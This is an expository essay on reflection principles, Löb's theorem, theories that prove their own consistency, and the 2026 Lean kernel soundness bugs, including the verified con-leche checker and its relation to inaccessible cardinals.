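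Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent, over PA, to induction up to ε₀, the one step in Gentzen's consistency proof that PA cannot formalize. PA proves that it can prove induction up to each smaller ordinal, and reflection combines these results into induction up to ε₀.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

The union of R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, called R(ω), is another theory whose axioms a program can list. Gödel's theorem applies to it too, so R(ω) does not prove its own consistency. Adding reflection for R(ω) gives R(ω+1), and the sequence continues. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a similar sequence that adds consistency statements and extends up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, the first ordinal too large for any program to describe.

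Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939, hoping to overcome incompleteness. He found that for every program X that never halts, some theory at stage ω+1 proves that X never halts. This does not get around Gödel's theorem, because the information that X never halts is already built into the choice of theory.

A theory at stage ω needs a program that lists the earlier theories. Let E be such a program, and let U be the union of everything E lists. Given n, E runs X for n steps. If X has not halted, E lists R(n), as it should. If X has halted, E instead lists U⁺, the theory consisting of U plus reflection for U. (A program can refer to its own code, so E can describe U⁺.)

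U⁺ now proves that X never halts. Suppose X halts. Then U includes U⁺, and so it includes the axiom Con(U). By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. This contradicts Con(U), which is an axiom of U⁺, so X never halts. The argument doesn't use anything about what X does beyond the supposition that it halts.

If X never halts, E lists R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, and U⁺ is a sound theory at stage ω+1. If X halts, U contains reflection for itself and is inconsistent. So someone who accepts U⁺ because it is "stage ω+1" must already know that X never halts. This knowledge is hidden in the program that names the ordinal, called its *ordinal notation*.

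In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that with uniform reflection and suitable notations, every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage. This doesn't give a method for discovering truths, because finding a suitable notation can require as much knowledge as settling the sentence itself. Feferman also studied *autonomous* progressions, which allow a step to an ordinal only after an earlier theory in the sequence has proved that its ordering has no infinite descent. This restriction stops the choice of notation from supplying hidden information, but the progression is then no longer guaranteed to prove every true sentence.

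### Does accepting a theory commit you to reflection?

Feferman wrote in 1991 that incompleteness pointed from any single system to larger ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Walter Dean named this view the *implicit commitment thesis*. It holds that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove. The usual candidates are the theory's consistency and its reflection statements.

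It would be odd to accept the axioms of PA and add that some of their consequences may be false. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) builds on this to argue that someone who is mathematically certain of a theory's axioms can also be certain of every reflection statement □P → P, without needing a theory of truth. Being mathematically certain here means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. A ground for doubting □P → P would have to be a plausible scenario in which the axioms prove P but P fails. In any such scenario an axiom fails too, and certainty about the axioms rules that out.

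This argument is convincing for someone who is certain, but it does not easily extend to weaker grounds for belief. Brauer points out that a version for ordinary justification would imply that no one could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. Yet Quine's readers in 1940 presumably had decent reasons to accept ML, the system that Rosser later proved inconsistent.

Łełyk and Nicolai instead start from two principles about commitment. The first, invariance, is that commitments carry over between axiom lists when a weak theory can verify that proofs from one list translate efficiently into proofs from the other. The second is that if a weak theory can verify that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits a person to "for every x, A(x)".

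We can add to T's axioms every sentence of the form "if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m)", for particular numbers n and m. T already proves each of them, so by invariance, accepting the longer list commits a person to nothing new. But since all the instances are axioms, a person who accepts the list is committed to the general statement, which is uniform reflection for φ. Either principle can hold alone without adding to T's arithmetical theorems, at least for theories axiomatized in the usual way, by schemes such as induction.

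This derivation is less neutral than it looks. T proves the added sentences even if some of its theorems are false, so someone unsure about T could grant that the added sentences are theorems and still refuse to treat them as axioms to generalize from. Brauer also ties commitment to a particular description of the axioms, since a person may have good reason to accept a theory under one description and not another. This is hard to reconcile with a principle that lets commitments transfer freely between axiom lists.

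Dean argues against the thesis by citing positions he calls epistemically stable, on which the reasons for accepting a theory support nothing stronger. William Tait identified finitary mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory with only quantifier-free induction. Uniform reflection for EA, a still weaker theory, already gives full induction, which a finitist of this kind rejects. Daniel Isaacson held that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that one can see directly from the structure of the natural numbers or derive from other such truths. Reflection for PA would add induction up to ε₀. If either position is coherent, a person can accept a theory without being committed to its reflection statements.

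Brauer replies that Tait's finitist can accept each axiom of PRA but has no general concept of a function, and so cannot grasp PRA as a whole and accept it under one description. He concedes to Isaacson's position that a creature might understand the numbers well enough to accept PA and yet lack the general concept of a proof. He therefore restricts the thesis to those who have that concept, which people generally have or can acquire. The restricted thesis still applies to mathematicians, but in restricting it Brauer also grants Dean's main point, that the commitment comes partly from what a person brings to the axioms.

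Nicolai and Piazza look for a commitment that all these positions can share. They propose a *semantic core*: a truth predicate with the usual rules for "not", "and" and "for all", plus the claim that all the theory's axioms are true. These additions prove no new arithmetical sentences. They don't yield reflection, because showing that every *theorem* is true takes an induction on the length of proofs, applied to a statement about truth, which the core omits. Whether to add that induction, or reflection itself, depends on why one accepted the theory, so a finitist would decline to add either while Feferman would be willing to.

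Cezary Cieśliński approaches the question through a formal theory of what it is reasonable to believe. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) analyses this theory and argues that the formal results favour it over its main competitors. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, holds that reflecting on a theory one accepts can give a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. Horsten's description seems the most accurate for PA. Most people who believe Con(PA) because they accept PA have made explicit a trust they already had, without finding independent evidence that PA is consistent. Such reflection gives no reason to trust PA to someone who doesn't already trust it.

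### Finite machines

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but real computers can search through only finitely many proofs. Let □[k]P mean that P has a proof of at most k characters. For any fixed k and any P, T does prove □[k]P → P, because only finitely many texts have at most k characters. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P. If none is, T can prove that □[k]P is false by checking them all. But the number of texts grows exponentially with k, so this check is infeasible for proofs of any useful length.

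A practical guarantee would need a short, general argument that works for every k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that Löb's theorem returns for arguments of this kind. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. The theorem has three conditions:

- The proof system can represent all computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations.
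- A computable function E limits the cost of reasoning about proofs. If a sentence has a proof of k characters, the statement that it has one must itself have a proof of at most E(k) characters, and the system must be able to prove a corresponding fact about itself.
- The limit f is computable and eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c · log k), for every constant c.

If the system then proves

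∀k(□[f(k)]p(k) → p(k))

there is a number k̂ such that it also proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂. Critch expects E to grow only in proportion to k in systems designed for easy checking, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows the eleven lines above while keeping track of proof lengths. It replaces L with a formula L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Each step makes the proofs somewhat longer, and g has to be small enough for the total to stay below f(k). This works only once k is large enough, which is why the conclusion starts at k̂. If k does not appear in p, the result is the original theorem.

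Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

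Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when their search limit k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k) within the limit, so the system proves □[k]p(k) → p(k) for every k. By the bounded theorem, it then proves p(k) for all large k. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and all of them either predicted that both programs would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Mutual defection seems plausible because each program seems to wait for the other, so both searches should run out. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates on finding a suitably short proof that the other will.

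FairBot's reflection statement is provable because the program acts on the proof it finds, which makes the conclusion true. Finding a proof that X never halts doesn't change what X does, so the reflection statement for that claim can't be proved this way.

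## Theories that do prove their own consistency

Some theories prove a sentence that states their own consistency. Either they don't satisfy every assumption of Gödel's second theorem, or the sentence is not the standard Con(T). For someone who doubts such a theory, it matters whether an inconsistent theory built the same way would yield the same proof.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

The logician Dan Willard spent 25 years constructing theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) reviews them. Their language has subtraction, division (rounded down), logarithms, roots and a few other functions whose value never exceeds the largest input. It also has addition and doubling, but no symbol for multiplication.

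The language can still express x · y = z. If x and y are not 0, z is their product when z/x rounds down to y and (z − 1)/x rounds down to something less than y. The system can therefore prove that 6 · 7 = 42 and, for any fixed bound, that any two numbers up to that bound have a product. It does not prove that multiplication is *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a product. Willard can still arrange for the system to prove a translation of every PA theorem of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is easy to check.

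Totality matters because it affects how quickly a theory can prove that large numbers exist. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2^(2^100), so a theory with total multiplication can prove in about a hundred steps that this number exists. With doubling alone, proving this takes about 2^100 steps. Gödel's argument requires the theory to show that if one proof exists, certain longer proofs with far larger code numbers also exist. Willard's systems cannot show that numbers of that size always exist.

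Willard also changes the rules of proof. Ordinary systems have modus ponens, which derives Q from P and P → Q. His main system uses semantic tableaux, in which a proof of Q starts from ¬Q and takes it apart until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux yield the same theorems, but the proofs can be vastly longer. As a result, the theory no longer has the second derivability condition, which combines proofs of P → Q and P into a proof of Q.

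How much arithmetic such a theory can prove depends on its deduction method. Pudlák and Solovay proved that a natural theory with modus ponens cannot prove its own consistency if it proves even that every number has a successor. A theory that uses tableaux instead can prove that addition is total and still prove its own consistency. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that the tableau systems can no longer do this once they also prove that multiplication is total.

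The system's proof of its own consistency is one line long, because Willard adds the consistency statement as an axiom: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence." Anyone can add such an axiom to PA, but the result is inconsistent, since it proves its own consistency and meets all the other assumptions of Gödel's theorem. The axiom is therefore no evidence of consistency. Willard has to show from outside the system that adding it does not create an inconsistency, and his argument assumes that the theory he starts from is true of the natural numbers. If that theory is PA, someone who doubts PA has no reason to accept the argument.

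*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example, which keeps modus ponens and has no axiom about its own consistency. The theory proves that each particular finite set built up from the empty set exists, but any finitely many of its axioms have a finite model. Pudlák's version of Gödel's theorem, which covers every theory that can reproduce Robinson arithmetic, therefore does not apply to it. Robinson arithmetic has finitely many axioms, so reproducing it would take only finitely many axioms of the set theory. This is impossible because those axioms have a finite model and Robinson arithmetic has only infinite ones.

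Any contradiction in Pakhomov's theory would follow from finitely many of its axioms, but every finite set of its axioms has a model and is therefore consistent. This argument gives a doubter good reason to trust the theory, and it does not rely on the theory's proof of its own consistency.

### Feferman's cautious axioms

Under Feferman's cautious description of PA's axioms, mentioned earlier, the n-th axiom counts only if PAₙ, the theory with only the first n axioms, is consistent. *Extensional Independence* (2025) mentions this version as one of many possible variations. Let □ᶜP mean that P has a proof from axioms that count, and let Conᶜ(PA) be ¬□ᶜ⊥. PA proves Conᶜ(PA) as follows.

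1. Suppose that some derivation of ⊥ uses only axioms that count.
2. Pure logic does not yield ⊥, so the derivation uses at least one axiom. Let n be the position of the last one in the list.
3. The n-th axiom counts, so PAₙ is consistent.
4. The derivation uses only the first n axioms, so PAₙ is inconsistent.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so there is no such derivation.

This self-certificate is correct. Since PA is consistent, every axiom counts, so □ᶜ holds of exactly PA's theorems, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes.

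But the argument uses no facts about PA's axioms, so it works for any list. Suppose we insert 0 = 1 into the list as axiom number 1,000. The enlarged theory is inconsistent, but PA still proves the cautious consistency statement for the new list. The statement is even true, because only the first 999 axioms count. PA likewise proves a cautious consistency statement for ML, Quine's inconsistent system of 1940, so that proof would not have alerted his readers to the inconsistency.

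To learn anything about PA from Conᶜ(PA), a doubter would need to know that all the axioms count. If they do, every PAₙ is consistent, and therefore so is PA. Conversely, if PA is consistent, all the axioms count. PA can prove this equivalence, so the doubter would need to know Con(PA) itself.

The construction avoids Gödel's theorem because □ᶜ fails the third derivability condition. The first condition holds because PA proves Con(PAₙ) for each particular n and can therefore prove that any given axiom counts. The second holds because two proofs that use only axioms that count can be joined as usual. The third would require PA to prove that whenever P has a cautious proof, this fact has a cautious proof. That fact includes the consistency of some PAₙ, which no finite calculation establishes. PA's proofs of Con(PAₙ) use axioms further down the list, and PA cannot prove in general that those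 count.

Rosser's provability predicate gives another correct but uninformative certificate of consistency. It accepts a proof of P only if no proof of ¬P has a smaller code number. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code number k. An acceptable proof of 0 = 1 would need a code number smaller than k, and PA can check that none of the finitely many candidates proves 0 = 1.

### Artemov's consistency scheme

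Artemov keeps the standard axioms and the standard proof formula, but he denies that consistency is properly a single sentence. He takes it to be a scheme, an infinite list with one sentence for each number n:

"n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1"

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that Con(PA) is stronger than this list of sentences. PA already proves every sentence on the list, so adding them all as axioms gives no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) does. In a nonstandard model, the "for all x" in Con(PA) also covers elements that correspond to no actual derivation. If consistency means only what the list states, the unprovability of Con(PA) does not show that consistency is unprovable.

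Artemov proves the whole scheme with selector proofs, the verified programs described earlier. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, illustrates the idea with a theory that starts from PA and adds Con(PA), then the consistency of the result, and so on through all finite stages. Any derivation in this theory belongs to some stage, and the consistency of that stage is one of the theory's axioms. So the theory proves of each derivation that it does not end in 0 = 1. For PA, Mostowski's proofs that the finite parts are consistent replace these axioms.

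The idea drew objections as soon as Artemov circulated it in 2019. In *Forward*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) thought that logicians had long known such results about weaker schemes and saw no new philosophical insight in them. Richard Kimberly Heck likewise found little in it beyond the known fact that PA proves its fragments consistent.

A further objection is that Con(PA) does not express the stronger claim. The variables of PA are meant to range over the natural numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) means only that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. Nonstandard models explain why PA cannot prove this sentence, but they don't change its meaning. If they did, x + y = y + x would also be a claim about nonstandard elements.

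Artemov replies that what PA can prove depends on all its models, so when two statements are equivalent for the ordinary numbers, PA may still prove only one of them. He adds that mathematicians already accept proofs of schemes. PA proves the principle of complete induction, for instance, only through a recipe that yields a separate proof for each formula. Anyone who rejects selector proofs would have to deny that PA proves this principle.

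This is a fair defence of schemes, but proving one can take very little. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, considers any property F that a computation can check and shows that T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when

T ⊢ Con(T) → ∀x F(x)

If T is PA and F(x) is "x does not code a derivation of 0 = 1", the condition becomes PA ⊢ Con(PA) → Con(PA), which holds because the implication is a tautology. By the same criterion, PA has a selector proof of the instances of its own Gödel sentence. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

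The criterion also clarifies an exchange about Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Chow objected that if proving each instance were enough, a proof of the conjecture by any method would make it finitarily provable. Artemov replied that he had not proposed such a general principle. Under his later definition, PA has a selector proof of the conjecture exactly when PA + Con(PA) proves it.

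Artemov does not accept selector proofs that use Weaver's two cases as proofs of consistency. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) constructs such a selector proof for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. He distinguishes this kind from selector proofs that, like Artemov's, find the axioms a derivation uses and then prove those axioms consistent. He extends the second kind to ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

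Even the better kind of consistency proof can certify an inconsistent theory. Artemov's construction covers every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. This includes PA + ¬Con(PA), which therefore proves both the scheme for its own consistency and the sentence stating that it is inconsistent. It also includes the inconsistent theory obtained by adding 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom. Given a derivation of 0 = 1 in that theory, the program still outputs a formally valid proof that the derivation does not contain 0 = 1.

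Artemov answers that a consistency proof also needs a sound informal argument, which an inconsistent theory cannot have. But the informal argument relies on the axioms in doubt, and he acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T. He says its advantage is that someone who trusts T can establish T's consistency without accepting any new principles.

Anton Freund raised a more practical difficulty. Hilbert wanted to be able to conclude that a claim about all numbers is true if PA proves it and anyone can check its individual instances. Con(PA) would justify this step, but the scheme does not. Adding the scheme gives PA no new theorems, so by Löb's theorem PA still proves □P → P only when it proves P.

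### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver adds a new predicate to arithmetic, written here as W(P), for "P is assertible". He means that P has a perfect rational justification, whether or not it has a proof in any particular formal system. His axioms let W pass through the logical vocabulary. For example, if P → Q and P are assertible, so is Q, and if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. Two further principles matter most:

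- *Capture*: P → W(P), for every sentence P.
- The *jump axiom*: all the other axioms of the system are assertible.

The system then proves that all its theorems are assertible. The jump axiom implies that the other axioms are assertible, and the jump axiom itself is assertible by capture. Each step of a proof preserves assertibility, so the result follows for all theorems by induction on proof length.

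It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each n, it proves that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, using the two cases given earlier for PA. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and so is the general statement. PA cannot move from the instances to the general statement, because provability has no corresponding principle.

Weaver leaves out *release*, the principle W(P) → P. With release, the system would prove

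□P → W(P) → P

for every P. It would then prove all its own reflection statements, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. A sentence L that is equivalent to ¬W(L) gives the contradiction more directly. If L holds, it is not assertible, but capture makes it assertible. So the system proves ¬L. By release, W(L) would imply L, so the system would also prove ¬W(L), which is equivalent to L.

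Ordinary logic would cause trouble too, because if the system could assume that L is either assertible or not, it would prove W(0 = 1). Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain W.

Without release, "every theorem is assertible" can be trivially true. Weaver points out that all his axioms hold if we count every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. If the underlying arithmetic is PA + ¬Con(PA), the system even proves W(0 = 1), because it proves both that 0 = 1 is provable and that whatever is provable is assertible. The system is still consistent if PA is.

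Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But a doubter wants to establish that soundness, and the system proves the same theorem about itself whether or not the arithmetic is sound. Weaver's own aim was to let a machine act on "P is assertible" whenever it may act on P.

### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach looks for the source of the problem in the logic of knowledge and belief, where K(P) means that an agent knows P and B(P) that the agent believes it. He identifies four ingredients that together yield Löb's theorem:

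- the language contains self-referential sentences;
- an agent who knows P → Q and P also knows Q;
- the agent knows every theorem of the logic;
- an agent who knows P knows that they know it.

The last three correspond to the derivability conditions. Standard logics of knowledge have all three, and with the truth axiom K(P) → P this leads to the inconsistency described earlier. Standard logics of belief also become inconsistent, because they have an axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions.

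Ahrenbach drops the fourth ingredient for both knowledge and belief. He instead requires only that an agent who believes P does not also believe that they don't know P. A second, weaker version requires that the agent does not know that they don't know P. He keeps the truth axiom, and he keeps self-reference because people can reason about self-referential sentences.

This blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but the part about knowledge is still inconsistent. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬K(D).

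1. K(D) → D, by the truth axiom.
2. K(D) → ¬K(D), from line 1 and the equivalence.
3. ¬K(D), from line 2.
4. D, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. K(D), because the agent knows every theorem.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and no step uses what Ahrenbach removed. His proof that the logics are safe uses models that contain no sentence like D. To keep self-reference, he would also have to restrict the truth axiom or the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

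Dropping the fourth ingredient works better for belief. Feferman's □ᶜ satisfies the basic principles that Ahrenbach keeps for belief alone, since it obeys the first two derivability conditions and PA proves ¬□ᶜ⊥. Self-reference is available in PA, so these principles are consistent with self-reference. But "I do not believe contradictions" is an axiom of the logic, and an agent with contradictory beliefs could accept it too, so the agent's accepting it gives no evidence that it is true.

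## Lean's proof checker, verified inside Lean

A proof checker is a program that implements a formal system. Even if the system is consistent, a bug in the program can make it accept an invalid proof. Lean is a *proof assistant*, software in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. In October 2026 its developers released con-leche, a checker written in Lean, and a proof, also in Lean, that con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction. Because of Gödel's second theorem, the developers' proof has to assume that a certain set theory is consistent.

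### Lean and its kernel

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI systems now write proofs much longer than the whole library. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days to generate. Nobody reads such a proof line by line, so confidence in it depends on the program that checks it.

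Lean uses type theory where most mathematicians use set theory. Every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a statement is itself a type, whose members are the proofs of that statement. A proof of "if P, then Q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The statement False, Lean's counterpart of ⊥, is a type with no members. To check a proof, Lean's *kernel* works out the type of the proof expression and compares it with the statement.

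Users write short commands, and the elaborator, a much larger program than the kernel, expands them into full proof expressions. The elaborator can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel checks its output. Users can also export the expressions to a file and run a different checker on them. The main outside checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another is lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro.

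### The bugs of July and August 2026

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

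Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for checking untrusted proofs.

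De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel omitted a check on one part of certain complicated data-type definitions. The nanoda checker made that check but omitted a different one, and the disproof exploited both gaps. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported this part of the kernel's code. De Moura stresses that these were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

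Two separately written checkers will rarely accept the same false proof by accident. But someone looking for a false proof that passes both can combine a bug in one with an unrelated bug in the other, and AI systems have made such bugs much easier to find.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 30 July 2026), Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, and the one false proof that had attracted public attention passed both checkers.

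Paulson's main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory and simple type theory, users derive complicated data types and recursive functions from a few principles. A mistake in such a derivation can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the derivation. Lean's kernel has many of these constructions built in, and the Collatz bug was in one of them.

The search for bugs continued in August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on the 24th. *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes a trial release of 21 August that made the kernel reject a class of definitions that could previously escape its checks. The Lean Language Reference divides the summer's soundness bugs into two groups. Malicious programs could exploit the first group only from inside the kernel's own process. The second group could still be exploited after export to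 a file, so rerunning the official kernel separately would not reveal those bugs, but an outside checker such as nanoda would.

Testing cannot show that a kernel has no such bugs left. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that "this program has no exploit" is a claim about infinitely many inputs. A single exploit refutes it, but only a proof can establish it.

### Con-leche and the Riemann hypothesis

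Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recounts that he set Claude to work on a safer checker on 30 July. His first design would justify every step in set theory. Each Lean expression e would stand for a set [e]. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it would also prove that [e] = [e′], and whenever it found that e had type t, it would prove that [e] was a member of [t]. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

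Con-leche instead has one proof that covers all its runs. De Moura (2026) announced it on 15 October 2026, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche still needs 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and it finishes the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

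On 20 November Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checkers on it the same day and published the results as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026). The exported proof is more than 61 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 of the library's compiled modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised the checker's limit on computation steps.

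The older version of con-leche that came with Lean at the time declined the proof because it did not support one data type the proof uses. Con-leche's consistency proof covers only what the program accepts, so declining a proof does not conflict with it, and even a checker that accepted nothing would be consistent.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche, had also accepted the proof. According to the statement, both checkers have a formal proof, "relative to set theory", that they can't accept a false proof.

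### What Claude proved about con-leche

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems with their proofs. A model assigns a set to every type, and it assigns to every expression a member of its type's set. Con-leche's proof follows a model that Carneiro constructed in 2019. That model assigns to every statement either the empty set or a set with one member, and it assigns the empty set to False. It would have to assign a member of the empty set to a proof of False, so no environment that con-leche accepts can contain such a proof.

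The proof assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

### Why the proof needs an assumption

If Lean is consistent, Gödel's theorem rules out a version of this proof that makes no assumptions, at least for a checker that covers all of Lean's logic. Let □P mean "con-leche accepts some proof of P", with no limits on time or memory.

1. Suppose that con-leche accepts an assumption-free proof of ¬□False.
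2. The statements that con-leche can accept form a theory, which contains PA and much more.
3. □ satisfies the derivability conditions in this theory, for the same reasons as in PA.
4. The theory therefore proves its own consistency and meets the other requirements of the second theorem, so it is inconsistent. Con-leche would also accept a proof of False.

Claude proved a statement of the form A → ¬□False, where A is the assumption about set theory. Gödel's theorem allows this as long as Lean does not prove A.

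The assumption concerns very large sets, because Lean's types come in levels, called universes, and a model needs a bigger set for each level. Set theorists obtain such sets from *inaccessible cardinals*. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built up before reaching it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because such a proof would let it prove its own consistency.

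Let ZFCₙ be ZFC with the added axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals, and let ZFC∞ be ZFC with these axioms for every n. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to model set theory in a type theory like Lean's, with more universes for more inaccessible cardinals. Conversely, Carneiro's model interprets Lean in ZFC∞. Lean's type theory is therefore consistent exactly when ZFC∞ is, which logicians call *equiconsistency*. Any assumption that implies Lean is consistent also implies ZFC∞ is, so no weaker assumption would have been enough for con-leche.

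A checker that accepted only proofs within a fixed number of universes might not need the assumption. Lean can model each ZFCₙ, so it should be able to prove such a checker consistent, much as PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. Any Lean proof, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, uses only finitely many universes. But the consistency proof would use higher universes than the checker allows, so it would not reassure someone who trusts the lower universes and doubts the higher ones.

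Equiconsistency does not guarantee that Lean's theorems are true. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, although a proof in the second theory would hardly persuade anyone. Consistency is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every number has a certain property that a computation can check. As with the program that never halts, a consistent theory like Lean's can't prove a false claim of this kind, because a single calculation would refute it.

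The same reasoning does not work for the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no single calculation could refute it. Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove a stronger connection that covers every statement of second-order arithmetic, the language of numbers and sets of numbers. Lean proves such a statement exactly when ZFC∞ proves its usual translation. A mathematician who believes what ZFC∞ proves about numbers can therefore believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture.

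Bresolin and Mamino describe ZFC∞ as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". Gödel's theorem shows that this must mean a list of separate axioms, one for each n. A single axiom would imply that every ZFCₙ is consistent, and hence that ZFC∞ and Lean are consistent. Lean would then also have to prove its own consistency, since that is an arithmetical statement.

### Which doubts the proof removes

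Someone may doubt a Lean proof because they doubt Lean's logic. Con-leche's theorem reduces this to a doubt about set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Most mathematicians are familiar with set theory, and many have looked for contradictions in it. The theorem is therefore real progress for anyone worried about some peculiarity of Lean's type theory, but it doesn't help someone who doubts the set theory itself.

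A second possible source of error is the checker's code, where the Collatz bug was. The proof rules out this source of error for con-leche, provided that the official kernel was right to accept the proof. If con-leche had the official kernel's old bug, it would accept an environment that contains a proof of False. Such an environment has no model, so the theorem would be false.

The proof doesn't cover the compiler, the runtime system or the hardware, which can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault of this kind. A low-level text-handling function outside the kernel misbehaved when it received an enormous number, and Lean displayed check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Con-leche is a compiled Lean program, so it depends on Lean's compiler and on runtime code such as the library for very large integers.

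Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made using AI, is meant to reduce this third doubt. Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's have the same bug, so if both programs accept a proof, a compiler bug is unlikely to be the reason. Lean now also includes a version of its official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer. Faulty hardware is easier to deal with because anyone can repeat the check on another computer.

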